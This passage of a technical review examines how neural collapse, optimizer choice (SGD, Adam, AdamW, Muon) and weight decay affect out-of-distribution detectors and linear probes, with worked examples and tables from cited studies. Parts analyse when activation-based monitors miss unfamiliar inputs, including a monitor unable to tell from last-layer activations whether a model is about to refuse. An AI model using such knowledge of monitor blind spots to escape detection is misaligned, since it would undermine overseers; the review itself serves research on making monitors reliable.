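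Further training reduces the standard deviation to 0.03. The table gives the unfamiliar input's score from a refitted detector and from a frozen one.

| Position of the unfamiliar input | Distance from the class mean | Refitted score | Frozen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.8 | 6 | 6 |
| It stays where it was | 1.8 | 60 | 6 |
| It moves ten times closer to the mean | 0.18 | 6 | 0.6 |
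| It lands on the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the unfamiliar input stays where it was, a detector refitted after collapse scores it ten times higher than before. If the input moves proportionally closer to the class mean, its refitted score is no higher than before collapse. The frozen detector then misses it because its score of 0.6 is far below the alarm level. That score is still above the typical score of a familiar input, about 0.17, so the detector ranks the two correctly and only its threshold is wrong. No detector that reads this layer can detect an unfamiliar input that lands exactly on the class mean.

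It is hard to guarantee that the features of unfamiliar inputs stay away from the class means, because training never measures where those features fall. If a cat-and-dog classifier mistakes an image of an airplane for a dog, for example, the image's features could be at the dog mean.

The argument can also fail for new inputs from familiar classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, test images did not collapse as the training images did. Suppose the spread of training inputs in the example falls to 0.03, but the spread of new familiar inputs falls only to 0.15. A detector fitted on the training inputs would then flag about 89% of new familiar inputs at the old alarm level of 4. It would still rank the unfamiliar input above nearly all of them, because that input's score of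 60 is much higher than their typical score of about 9. Fitting the detector and its threshold on familiar inputs held out from the network's training would avoid the false alarms.

Scores based on logits do not measure distance in units of spread, so they need a separate argument. In a fully collapsed network, the last layer's weights lie in the same plane as the class means. The unfamiliar input at (1, 0, 1.8) therefore gets the same logits as an ordinary member of the class at (1, 0, 0), and so the same energy and softmax confidence, however tight the classes become.

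### An experiment with a collapsed and an uncollapsed part

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks whose main body, the encoder, collapses less than the two-layer "projector" between it and the last layer. They discouraged collapse in the encoder by adding a penalty that pushes each activation away from its nearest neighbor in the batch. They encouraged collapse in the projector by fixing its weights in a simplex pattern and dividing its output by its norm. Haas, Yolland and Rabus had earlier linked this normalization to collapse.

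The networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other image datasets. Detection was measured with the energy score, and transfer by training a small classifier on the encoder's or projector's activations to label the new images. Each cell below gives the figure for the encoder, then for the projector. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Network | NC1 | Unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) | Transfer error |
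|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175, 0.393 | 87.62%, 65.10% | 41.85%, 66.36% |
| ResNet18 | 1.762, 0.341 | 86.17%, 69.70% | 47.72%, 63.08% |
| ResNet34 | 0.737, 0.252 | 85.06%, 70.52% | 50.65%, 61.60% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.769, 2.748 | 90.89%, 83.16% | 52.63%, 63.53% |
| ViT-Small | 1.610, 0.822 | 91.37%, 82.14% | 51.05%, 62.61% |

In all five networks, the more collapsed part was better at detection but worse at transfer. Across the layers of VGG17, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. The transfer result matters for probes because a probe is often used to find a property that the network's training labels did not include. A developer who needs both a probe and an OOD score may get better results by attaching them to different layers.

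However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collapse. The projector also comes later in the network than the encoder, has fixed weights and produces outputs of constant length, and any of these differences could affect the energy score. In the three-class example, dividing (1, 0, 1.8) by its norm gives about (0.49, 0, 0.87). The largest logit falls by about half, so the energy score can now distinguish the input from a familiar one, even though the classes are no tighter.

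Harun and colleagues also trained variants of the VGG17 model, each with one part of the design changed. The table lists them by the projector's NC1, from most to least collapsed.

| Variant of the VGG17 model | Projector NC1 | Unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer also fixed as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No penalty against encoder collapse | 0.260 | 67.46% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73% |
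| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Main model | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Stronger penalty against encoder collapse | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |

A low NC1 is not enough to conclude that a network will detect unfamiliar inputs well. The last column does not rise steadily, as it would if NC1 determined how well detection works. The most collapsed variant missed more unfamiliar images than the main model, and the one-layer projector missed 22 percentage points more than the main model despite having almost the same NC1. An ordinary VGG17 without a projector was more collapsed than the main model's encoder (NC1 of 0.766 versus 2.175), yet it missed 95% of unfamiliar images, compared with 88%.

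Results also differed widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. The VGG17 encoder missed 98% of the CIFAR-100 images and 82% of the flowers, while its projector missed 48% and 42%. But both parts missed at least 99% of the aircraft images, and the projector still missed 76% of the pets. The training classes included "wing" and more than a dozen dog breeds, so the misses may be due to many of these images landing close to a familiar class. If so, collapse would not help to detect them.

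Because Harun and colleagues used only the energy score, their results don't show whether collapse improves detection with Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbor scores. They also trained with AdamW, whereas Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, and the choice of optimizer affects collapse.

### Detectors built on collapse

Some detectors use the geometry of collapse directly. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a fifth property of neural collapse in *NECO*, called NC5, in which the average activation of unfamiliar inputs becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training continues. They observed this trend in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar images.

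Their detector, NECO, finds the few directions along which the training activations vary most. If *P* projects an activation *z* onto these directions, the score is

NECO(*z*) = ‖*Pz*‖ / ‖*z*‖

A NECO score near 1 means the activation lies almost entirely within the familiar directions, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. In the three-class example, where the class means lie in a plane, each mean scores 1 and the unfamiliar input at (1, 0, 1.8) scores 0.49. NECO can therefore detect an input that the energy score misses. But if that input moves to (1, 0, 0.18), its NECO score rises to 0.98.

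NC5 describes only the average of the unfamiliar inputs, so it can hold even when NECO misses every one of them. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs lie at (1, 0, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.87, 0.1) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0.1). Their average is (0, 0, 0.1), which is perpendicular to all three class means, so NC5 holds exactly. Yet each input is very close to a class mean and has a NECO score above 0.99. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives a score of zero for the average, not for every unfamiliar input. A developer who checks only NC5 could therefore overestimate how many unfamiliar inputs NECO will catch.

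In tests by Ben Ammar and colleagues, NECO was usually among the best detectors, but its lead varied. On an ImageNet vision transformer, its average FPR95 was 27.5%, compared with 29.5% for the next best method. On a second transformer, SwinV2, the figures were 59.2% and 66.7%, but two other methods had a higher AUROC. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 0.70, below the 0.75 of plain softmax confidence. NECO also did less well on DeiT, a transformer trained partly by distillation, and they suggest this training may be why.

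The transformer results reflect both geometry and the largest logit, because NECO multiplies its ratio by that logit for these models. On the first ImageNet transformer, the largest logit alone had an FPR95 of 33.1%, and adding the NECO ratio reduced it by 5.6 percentage points.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, based their detector, NCI, on the alignment between class means and last-layer weights. Let *w* be the last-layer weights of the predicted class and *μ* the overall mean of the training activations. The score is

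NCI(*z*) = cos(*w*, *z* − *μ*) ‖*w*‖ + *α*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is high when the centered activation points in the same direction as the weights. The second adds the sum of the absolute values of the activation's entries, multiplied by a small constant *α*, on the assumption that unfamiliar activations lie closer to the origin. A low total suggests an unfamiliar input.

Detection doesn't require full collapse. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for only 50 epochs, NCI distinguished house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence. But Liu and Qin note that the alignment term depends on how strongly the classes cluster, which is a problem for an ImageNet ResNet-50, whose classes cluster more loosely. They added the length term to compensate. However, in the three-class example, the length term makes the unfamiliar input at (1, 0, 1.8) look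 more familiar, because its activation is longer than a familiar one.

Later work has identified drawbacks to this approach. *BootOOD* (2025) criticizes NECO and related methods for relying on a strong separation in angle between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) examines the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax during training. Networks trained at a high temperature came closer to the perpendicular arrangement of NC5, and NECO detected unfamiliar images significantly better on them, but their last layers generalized worse to unfamiliar data. This supports the trade-off that Harun and colleagues found by varying a different training setting.

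A training method can also improve one detector while making another worse. PFS trains the network to move unfamiliar inputs into directions that don't affect the last layer's output. According to *GEODE* (2026), this gives strong detection from logits but destroys nearest-neighbor detection. A developer who adopts such a method therefore has to choose the detector at the same time.

### Collapse in language models

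A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. But Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modeling violates all four conditions under which researchers usually observe collapse:

- The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of features. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, far more than the entries in their activations, so their class means cannot form a simplex.
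- Classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. In TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, more than half of the training sequences start with "Once upon a time," but only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma.
- Training should continue past zero error, but most language models make only a few passes over their data.

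Ambiguous text is enough to prevent complete collapse. The model computes the same activation for "Once upon a time" whichever token comes next, but the next token determines the activation's class, which is the comma class in only some stories. The activation cannot equal two different class means, so some spread within classes remains however long training lasts.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, with 29,233 token classes, between 64 and 1,024 features, and up to ten passes over the data. Wider models and longer training reduced the spread within classes and made predictions match the nearest class mean more often. The class means could not form a simplex because there were far more classes than features, but they did spread more evenly over a sphere. The last layer's weights did not align with the class means as NC3 requires, so a detector such as NCI can't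 rely on that alignment in these models. Stronger weight decay (0.1 instead of 0.0005) strengthened the collapse-like properties.

To separate collapse from model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data. Differences in NC1 accounted for 19% of the variation in the loss on new text, and differences in agreement with the nearest class mean accounted for 49%. Collapse is therefore somewhat related to prediction quality even at a fixed model size. Wu and Papyan measured performance only by this loss, so the results don't show whether a more collapsed language model is easier to monitor. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) reports more collapse in models trained to reduce social bias, but this isn't evidence about detecting unfamiliar inputs either.

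Even complete collapse would group text by its next token, which may have little to do with safety. Suppose a model answers one prompt with "I can help with that" and another with "I can't help with that", and both replies begin with the same token. Full collapse at the last layer would give the two prompts the same activation at the position where the model predicts that token. A monitor reading that activation could not tell which request the model was about to refuse, although earlier layers might still contain the difference.

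*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines how this kind of information changes during training. Its simplest artificial language had 800 inputs, each describing a colored shape, and eight labels such as "red circle" and "blue star." The labels were separate classes, so they did not indicate that red circles and red squares share a color. Early in training, the transformers still placed inputs with the same color or shape closer together. After thousands of epochs, this arrangement weakened and the larger models approached the evenly spaced pattern of neural collapse.

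Such a change would harm a probe that has to generalize. In the fully collapsed state, the cosine between any two of the eight label means is −1/7. Suppose a developer trains a difference-of-means probe for color using only circles and squares. The direction it finds is perpendicular to the means for red triangles and blue triangles, so the probe does no better than chance on the color of a triangle. A new linear probe trained on all eight labels could still separate red from blue. Before the collapse, when red shapes lay close together, the first probe could have worked on triangles too.

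Zhao and colleagues also measured earlier layers and found that the arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, while the arrangement by meaning could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. But their models saw the same examples thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same sequence occurs when every example is new.

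## Optimizer, weight decay and learning rate

Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but many developers use other optimizers. Networks trained with different optimizers can reach the same accuracy with differently arranged activations, partly because the optimizers apply weight decay differently. Few experiments have tested whether these differences in activations change how well detectors work.

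### Where weight decay enters the update

Let *W* be a matrix of weights, *G* the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The simplest form of SGD is *W* ← *W* − η*G*, where the arrow means the right side replaces *W*. Instead of *G*, most optimizers use a running total or average of recent gradients, called momentum and written *M* below. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how slowly old gradients fade from *M*.

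| Optimizer | Running quantities | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | *M* ← β*M* + *G* + λ*W* | *W* ← *W* − η*M* |
| SGDW, decoupled decay | *M* ← β*M* + *G* | *W* ← (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*M* |
| Adam, coupled decay | *M* ← β₁*M* + (1 − β₁)(*G* + λ*W*); *S* ← β₂*S* + (1 − β₂)(*G* + λ*W*)² | *W* ← *W* − η*M*/(√*S* + ε) |
| AdamW, decoupled decay | *M* ← β₁*M* + (1 − β₁)*G*; *S* ← β₂*S* + (1 − β₂)*G*² | *W* ← (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*M*/(√*S* + ε) |
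| Muon, decoupled decay | *M* ← β*M* + (1 − β)*G* | *W* ← (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*PQ*ᵀ, where *M* = *P*Σ*Q*ᵀ |

Adam and AdamW do the squaring, division and square root separately for each weight. *S* tracks the typical squared gradient, so dividing by √*S* makes steps about the same size for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The table omits a correction that both optimizers make in their first steps.

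Coupled weight decay adds λW to the gradient, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are identical for SGD without momentum, but they differ for Adam and can move a weight in opposite directions late in training. Suppose a weight equals 1, λ is 0.01, and the loss gradient has shrunk to −0.001. Adam with coupled decay adds the decay term to the gradient first and gets +0.009. If we ignore the averaging, Adam then divides this gradient by its size, which lowers the weight by the full learning rate η. AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, raises the weight by η based on the loss gradient alone and subtracts only 0.01η for decay, so the weight grows by 0.99η.

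Muon treats the gradient as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. The factorization *M* = *P*Σ*Q*ᵀ splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, with their strengths (the singular values) in Σ. Muon discards Σ, so a direction with strength 0.1 gets as large a step as one with strength 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the language models pretrained with Muon, and notes that embedding and output layers still use AdamW. A language model's last layer may therefore keep the same update rule even when its developer switches to Muon.

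### NC0, the sum of the last layer's weights

*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers using a new metric, NC0. NC0 is the length of the sum of the last layer's weight vectors for all classes, divided by the number of features.

NC0 must approach zero if a network collapses fully. In the earlier three-class example, the class means add up to zero. If the weights line up with the means, as NC3 requires, the weights must add up to zero too. But an NC0 near zero doesn't prove that a network has collapsed, because the weights can add up to zero while the classes are still widely scattered.

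SGD drives NC0 to zero because the loss has no influence on the sum. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three logits are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Each class's weight gradient is its derivative multiplied by the same activation, so the weight gradients cancel as well. Only weight decay can then change the sum. With decoupled decay and a constant learning rate, the sum after *t* steps is

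sum after *t* steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ × initial sum

This holds for any network whose last layer is linear. With coupled decay, momentum also accumulates the decay term, so the sum shrinks at a rate of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step when ηλ is small. With a momentum of β = 0.9, it shrinks about ten times faster than without momentum.

Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient break this cancellation. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues proved this for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, with the activations fixed in a fully collapsed arrangement and only the last layer trained. With ten classes, a step of ordinary gradient descent raises one of the ten weights attached to a feature by 0.9 units and lowers the other nine by 0.1 units each, so their sum doesn't change. A step of sign descent raises one weight by 1 unit and lowers the other nine by 1 unit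 each, so the sum falls by 8.

Decoupled decay pulls the sum back in proportion to its size, and the two forces balance when the sum for each feature is 8/λ away from zero. Stronger decay moves this limit closer to zero, but the limit never reaches zero. With coupled decay, the growing term λ*W* eventually reverses the sign of some updates. NC0 rises at first and later falls, and it can reach zero if the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. A summary table in the paper swaps the two sign descent results, but the theorems and experiments match the description here.

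### Collapse metrics across 3,900 training runs

To test the theory on real networks, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, ResNet9 and VGG9, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. They used six optimizers, each with three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay, for 3,888 runs of 200 epochs. They analyzed only the 2,500 or so runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

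The next table gives the final metrics for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, with the change since the start of training in parentheses. Signum is sign descent with momentum, and SignumW adds decoupled weight decay. The formulas for NC2 and NC3 differ slightly from those given earlier, so their values are comparable only within this table.

| Metric | SGD | SGDW | Adam | AdamW | Signum | SignumW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
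| NC0 | 0.0002 (down over 99.5%) | 0.55 (−68.9%) | 0.34 (−80.6%) | 5.33 (more than doubled) | 0.78 (−55.3%) | 3,186 (more than doubled) |
| NC1 | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.13 (−98.1%) | 0.30 (−95.7%) |
| NC2 | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.46 (−42.4%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.50 (−36.8%) | 1.15 (+44.2%) |
| NC3 | 0.35 (−75.1%) | 0.80 (−43.5%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) | 0.58 (−59.0%) | 1.40 (−1.2%) |

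SGDW's NC0 is probably high because it falls slowly, not because it converges to a different value. With a learning rate of 0.0679, reduced tenfold after one-third and two-thirds of training, and a weight decay of 0.0005, the formula above predicts that NC0 falls by 69%. The measured fall with these settings was 68.9%. In another SGDW run, with a weight decay of 0.05, NC0 fell to 0.00015. With AdamW, however, NC0 grew during training.

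Zhao, Cheng and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. This conclusion depends mainly on metrics other than NC1, the spread within classes, because AdamW reduced NC1 by 97%. In the AdamW run with the lowest NC3, which used a weight decay of 5, NC1 was 0.01 and NC2 was 0.14. Both were at least as low as in the corresponding runs with SGD, SGDW and Adam, but NC0 was 8.09 and NC3 was 0.49. The researchers call this "partial neural collapse."

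This distinction matters for monitors because NC0 and NC3 involve the last layer's weights, which Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors don't use when they read the second-to-last layer. The clusters of activations in the AdamW run were as tight as in any other run, though a developer who reads that AdamW prevents collapse might expect them to be loose.

However, a high NC0 could affect the energy score, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes energies without changing probabilities. Suppose the last layer's weights in the three-class example equal the class means, and training adds the vector (2, 0) to all three. The weights now add up to (6, 0), and NC3, the distance between weights and means, rises from 0 to 1.05 (unrelated directions give 1.41). The energy falls by 2 for an input at (1, 0) but rises by 1 for an input at (−0.5, 0.87), so an energy threshold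 would treat the classes differently. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues didn't test any detectors, so the size of this effect in real networks is unknown.

### Separating weight decay from other causes

Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay, so Zhao, Cheng and colleagues could blend them. They trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a total weight decay of 0.0005 and varied how much of it was coupled. As the coupled share rose from none (AdamW) to all (Adam), the neural collapse metrics NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy barely changed. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the difference in geometry.

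Even when the total weight decay is fixed, its effect can vary, because Adam rescales the coupled part and can make it much stronger. In the wider set of runs, AdamW's NC0 and NC3 values stayed well above Adam's even when AdamW's weight decay was several orders of magnitude higher, which partly answers this objection.

Two SGD runs showed that models with almost the same training loss can also differ in geometry. Both runs trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with a weight decay of 0.005, one with a momentum of 0.7 and the other with 0.9. Their final training losses were almost the same, but the run with more momentum was clearly more collapsed. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that momentum does more than speed up training. The higher momentum may also have acted like a higher learning rate. With a learning rate of η and a steady gradient, each step approaches about 3.3η times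 the gradient at a momentum of 0.7 and 10η times the gradient at 0.9. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

Weight decay mattered more than the length of training. Without it, SGD reached an NC1 of about 0.2 and an NC3 of about 0.7 after 2,000 epochs. The best run with weight decay reached an NC1 of about 0.02 and an NC3 of about 0.13 after 200 epochs. Training with AdamW for 2,000 epochs improved NC1 and NC2 for some strengths of decay, but hardly changed NC0 or NC3.

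The results are less certain for large models. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same contrast between Adam and AdamW. With both optimizers, in small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased, while NC3 fell and then rose. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues describe the transformer results as preliminary.

### Muon, Adam and the spread of features

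In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with SGD and AdamW (which they call Adam). They trained each image classifier for the same number of epochs with every optimizer, and each language model on the same amount of text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train GPT-style models well.

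The robustness tests used damaged inputs, such as blurred photographs and text with typing errors. The image figures below are accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption, so higher is better. The language figures are perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model and test | AdamW | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
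| ViT-S, corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, text with typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, text with typing errors | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

These tests measure generalization, not detection. Muon's lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was only 0.3 percentage points, and the GPT-2 Medium comparison used one run per optimizer. Because the models had equal training budgets rather than equal accuracy on clean inputs, some of Muon's advantage may come from better overall training.

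The transfer tests are closer to probing, because Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer to label satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat the other optimizers in all eight combinations of network and task. A probe for a property the training labels didn't include might therefore work better on a network trained with Muon, but these tasks are ordinary image classification. In the language tests, Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, so those results are weaker evidence about probes on frozen activations.

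Activations in models trained with Muon also spread across more directions. Averaged over the layers of GPT-2, their effective rank was 16.0, compared with 11.1 for AdamW. In ViT-S, it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for AdamW. This version of effective rank uses squared singular values without first subtracting the mean activation, so one large component shared by all inputs can push the result toward 1.

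A higher effective rank doesn't imply less collapse. For ViT-S, Ruan and colleagues calculated effective rank from each class's average activation. If 1,000 classes collapsed perfectly into a simplex, their centered means would have an effective rank of 999, even with no spread within any class. Muon could therefore increase effective rank by spacing the class means more evenly, which is part of collapse.

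A simplified model suggests why the optimizers differ. Ruan and colleagues analyzed classes arranged in groups, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Each input has a feature of strength *a* shared by its group and a feature of strength *b* specific to its class. With *n* classes per group, the ratio between how strongly the trained classifier separates groups and how strongly it separates classes within a group is

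Muon: √(*a*²*n* + *b*²)/*b*

Adam: 1 + *an*/*b*

If *a* and *b* are equal and each group has 100 classes, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam, so Muon puts relatively more weight on fine distinctions. The proof simplifies Adam to sign descent without momentum or weight decay and uses a single-layer classifier, so it shows a possible mechanism rather than what happens in GPT-2.

In other tests of generalization, the best optimizer varied. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a variant of Muon was consistently more robust than AdamW on CIFAR-10, but SGD did best in a smaller trial on ImageNet. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that Adam reached 94% accuracy on rotated digits, compared with 88% for SGD with momentum. On PACS, which tests whether a classifier copes with a change of style, such as from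 photographs to sketches, SGD with momentum reached 79% and Adam 71%.

### Learning rate and the intensity of feature learning

In "lazy" learning, a network's internal features hardly change, and its last layer learns to fit the training data by combining the features that were there at the start. In "rich" learning, the earlier layers develop new features for the task. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens as a network moves from lazy to very rich learning.

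The researchers changed a factor that scales the network's output, rather than the learning rate itself. A higher setting makes the middle layers learn faster relative to the last layer. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at different settings and froze the networks. They then trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset.

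Accuracy on the new classes rose as learning became richer, at settings around 0.1, and then fell sharply at around 1. Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images did not fall this way. A developer who chose the setting by CIFAR-10 accuracy could therefore end up with features that are much worse for a new probe. Refitting the probe wouldn't fix this, because the linear classifiers in the experiment were already fitted to each network's activations.

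Chou and colleagues explain the fall with "manifold capacity," which is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them linearly. They approximate it as

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/*R*²)/*D*

where *R* is the typical radius of a class's cloud of activations relative to its distance from the origin, and *D* is the number of directions in which the cloud varies. If *R* is 1 and *D* is 10, the capacity is 0.2, so separating 100 classes takes about 500 dimensions. If *R* doubles, the capacity falls to 0.125 and the same classes need about 800. In VGG-11, very rich learning increased the radius of the new classes and aligned their spread with the centers of other classes. In ResNet-18, the number of directions grew instead.

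The experiment measured whether a linear classifier could tell new classes apart, which is a different task from detecting that they are new. Detection could improve while this accuracy falls. For example, if the features of all new classes moved to the same place, far from every familiar class, a distance score would flag them easily, but the classifier could not tell them apart.

### Direct tests of detectors

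The most direct test of how optimizers affect detectors uses much smaller networks. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained a network with four main layers on either MNIST or FashionMNIST, using seven optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Adagrad. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, which set the initial weights, and compared seven out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. On FashionMNIST, the optimizers gave similar accuracy, between 95.6% and 97.1%.

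The best detector sometimes changed with the optimizer. When the task was to distinguish unfamiliar random noise from familiar images of clothing, in a network trained with SGD, Mahalanobis distance calculated on the logits had a much higher AUROC than softmax confidence. Softmax confidence did better when the network was trained with Adamax, a variant of Adam.

Random seeds also made a large difference. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that softmax confidence missed (FPR95), first across five seeds with Adam and then across the averages for the seven optimizers.

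| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Range over five Adam seeds | Range of optimizer averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 7.5–16.5% | 7.2–11.4% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 68.2–77.4% | 71.4–87.0% |

In the first row, changing only the seed mattered more than changing the optimizer did on average. The difference between the best and worst optimizers, SGD and Adam, was only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence because they were the extremes of seven. In the second row, the gap between Adam and Adagrad was about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who compares one network per optimizer can't tell whether a difference comes from the optimizer or the seed.

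The choice of training images mattered more than either. Averaged over optimizers, Mahalanobis distance missed 65% of clothing images when the network was trained on digits, but 10% of digits when it was trained on clothing. Softmax confidence had the opposite pattern, missing 9% of clothing images and 77% of digits. An optimizer that improves one detector on one pair of datasets may therefore not be a good general choice.

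Abdelzad and colleagues used their software's default settings for each optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.01 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of the optimizer and the learning rate. They left the study of learning rate for future work. They also stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved, which tends to happen before the long final phase in which collapse develops.

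Direct evidence on training length is also limited. Ben Ammar and colleagues tracked the average position of unfamiliar inputs as training continued, but this average can look ideal even when a detector misses every one of them.

In a small experiment that isolated weight decay, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) tested a cosine-based detector with and without decay on the last layer. The proposed design had one final layer and no decay on it, but a version with two final layers detected out-of-distribution inputs better with decay. The effect of weight decay thus depended on the network's structure.

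*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) combines adversarial training and new loss functions with an optimizer that favors weights whose loss changes little when they are slightly disturbed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method reduced FPR95 by 15 percentage points compared with an earlier defense. Because the method includes all of these changes, this figure doesn't show what the optimizer contributed.

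In all these tests, the detectors were fitted or calibrated separately for each network. FPR95, for example, uses a new threshold for every network. The results therefore don't show how many false alarms a developer would get by keeping an old threshold after retraining with a different optimizer.

### Does the optimizer affect detection through collapse?

None of these studies measured the optimizer, collapse and OOD detection in the same networks, so the claim that the optimizer changes OOD scores by changing collapse rests on separate findings. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues directly tested whether the optimizer changes collapse, with good control over weight decay. Abdelzad and colleagues directly tested whether the optimizer changes OOD scores and found some evidence that it does in small networks. The evidence that collapse changes OOD scores is weaker.

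The first two links also involve different parts of neural collapse. Coupled and decoupled weight decay differ most clearly in NC0 and NC3, but Harun and colleagues related detection to NC1. AdamW can make NC1 very low, so their finding gives little reason to expect switching from Adam to AdamW to worsen detection.

Even if both links concerned NC1, the conclusion wouldn't necessarily follow. Suppose the correlation of 0.77 that Harun and colleagues found between NC1 and detection error within one network also held across networks, and the choice between two optimizers correlated with NC1 at 0.6. The correlation between optimizer and detection error could still be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.97, because the optimizer could also affect detection in ways unrelated to NC1.

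The results of Abdelzad and colleagues don't show that collapse was responsible either. They list no weight decay among their optimizer settings, so the mechanism that Zhao, Cheng and colleagues identified may have played no part. Abdelzad and colleagues looked for patterns in the features that would explain why some optimizers suited some detectors, and found none. Krumpl and colleagues compared detectors on 56 ImageNet models, but those models differ in their complete training recipes, which makes it hard to isolate the optimizer's effect.

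Researchers could test the chain with the blend of Adam and AdamW, which changes the geometry gradually while accuracy stays about the same. They could train several seeds at each blend, measure NC0 and NC1, and refit an energy score and a Mahalanobis detector to every network. If the energy score changed with the blend but softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance did not, the vector shared by the last layer's weights would be a more likely cause than tighter classes.

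## Normalization in the network, in the score and in the probe

Researchers use the word "normalization" for three operations. Some network layers rescale activations. Other methods scale feature vectors to length 1, either while the network trains or when a detector scores an input. Many probes also standardize their inputs, using means and standard deviations stored from the probe's own training data. These operations remove different information, so they affect monitors differently.

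### What each operation removes

In the table, *z* is one activation with *d* entries, and *z*ⱼ is its *j*-th entry.

| Operation | Formula | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (network layer) | (*z*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ)/*s*ⱼ, with the mean and standard deviation of entry *j* over the current batch, or stored averages of them after training | During training, each entry's average and spread over the batch; after training, no differences between inputs |
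| Layer normalization (network layer) | (*z* − mean of its entries)/(standard deviation of its entries) | The activation's average entry and its overall size |
| RMSNorm (network layer) | *z*/√(mean of its squared entries) | The activation's overall size |
| Unit-length scaling (training or scoring) | *z*/‖*z*‖ | The activation's overall size |
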